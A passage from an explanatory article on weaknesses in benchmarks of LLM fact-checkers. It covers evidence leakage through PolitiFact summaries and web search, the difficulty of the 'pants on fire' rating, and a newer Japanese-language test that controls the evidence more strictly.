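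Removing the bracketed ratings wouldn't be enough, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus on each article's main conclusion when it wrote the summaries. A fairer test would leave out the matching article or remove all of the fact-checker's conclusions from it. The existing result is still useful to anyone building a tool that recognises old claims.

The web searches often found the answers too. Without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to the PolitiFact article on the same claim in 46% of its responses, and the mini version in 44%. Among responses with any link, the share was about 70% for both. These figures are a lower limit on leakage, because a model can read a page without citing it, and both models also cited Snopes and FactCheck.org. Most of the gain from search may therefore come from finding published verdicts. Comparing accuracy on claims with and without such a link would give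 a rough estimate of how much does. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a link in only 14 of 6,137 responses, and search didn't improve its score.

The low scores without summaries also call for caution, because a model could be good at telling true claims from false ones and still do badly on PolitiFact's scale. PolitiFact reserves "pants on fire" for false claims that are also ridiculous, and evidence alone can't settle which claims are ridiculous. Even with the summaries, GPT-4o Search found only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, and it probably rated most of the others "false".

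The models also often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing, even though the prompt told them to answer NEI if no summary was relevant. DeVerna and colleagues count every such rating as an error, which is slightly too strict because a summary of a similar claim might be enough to rate the claim. These cases make up only about 3% of the test, so failing nearly all of them would barely affect the overall scores.

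All 15 models are now old, and OpenAI's and Google's current models may search much better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) presents a newer test with stricter control over the evidence. Its 1,913 claims come from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Annotators judged each claim as of a fixed date, using web sources chosen in advance.

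All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details, although the direct answers matter most to the person asking. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference. Accuracy also fell when the models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources, as it did with the llama text. The four open models were also less accurate when they saw the full question and answer around the claim.
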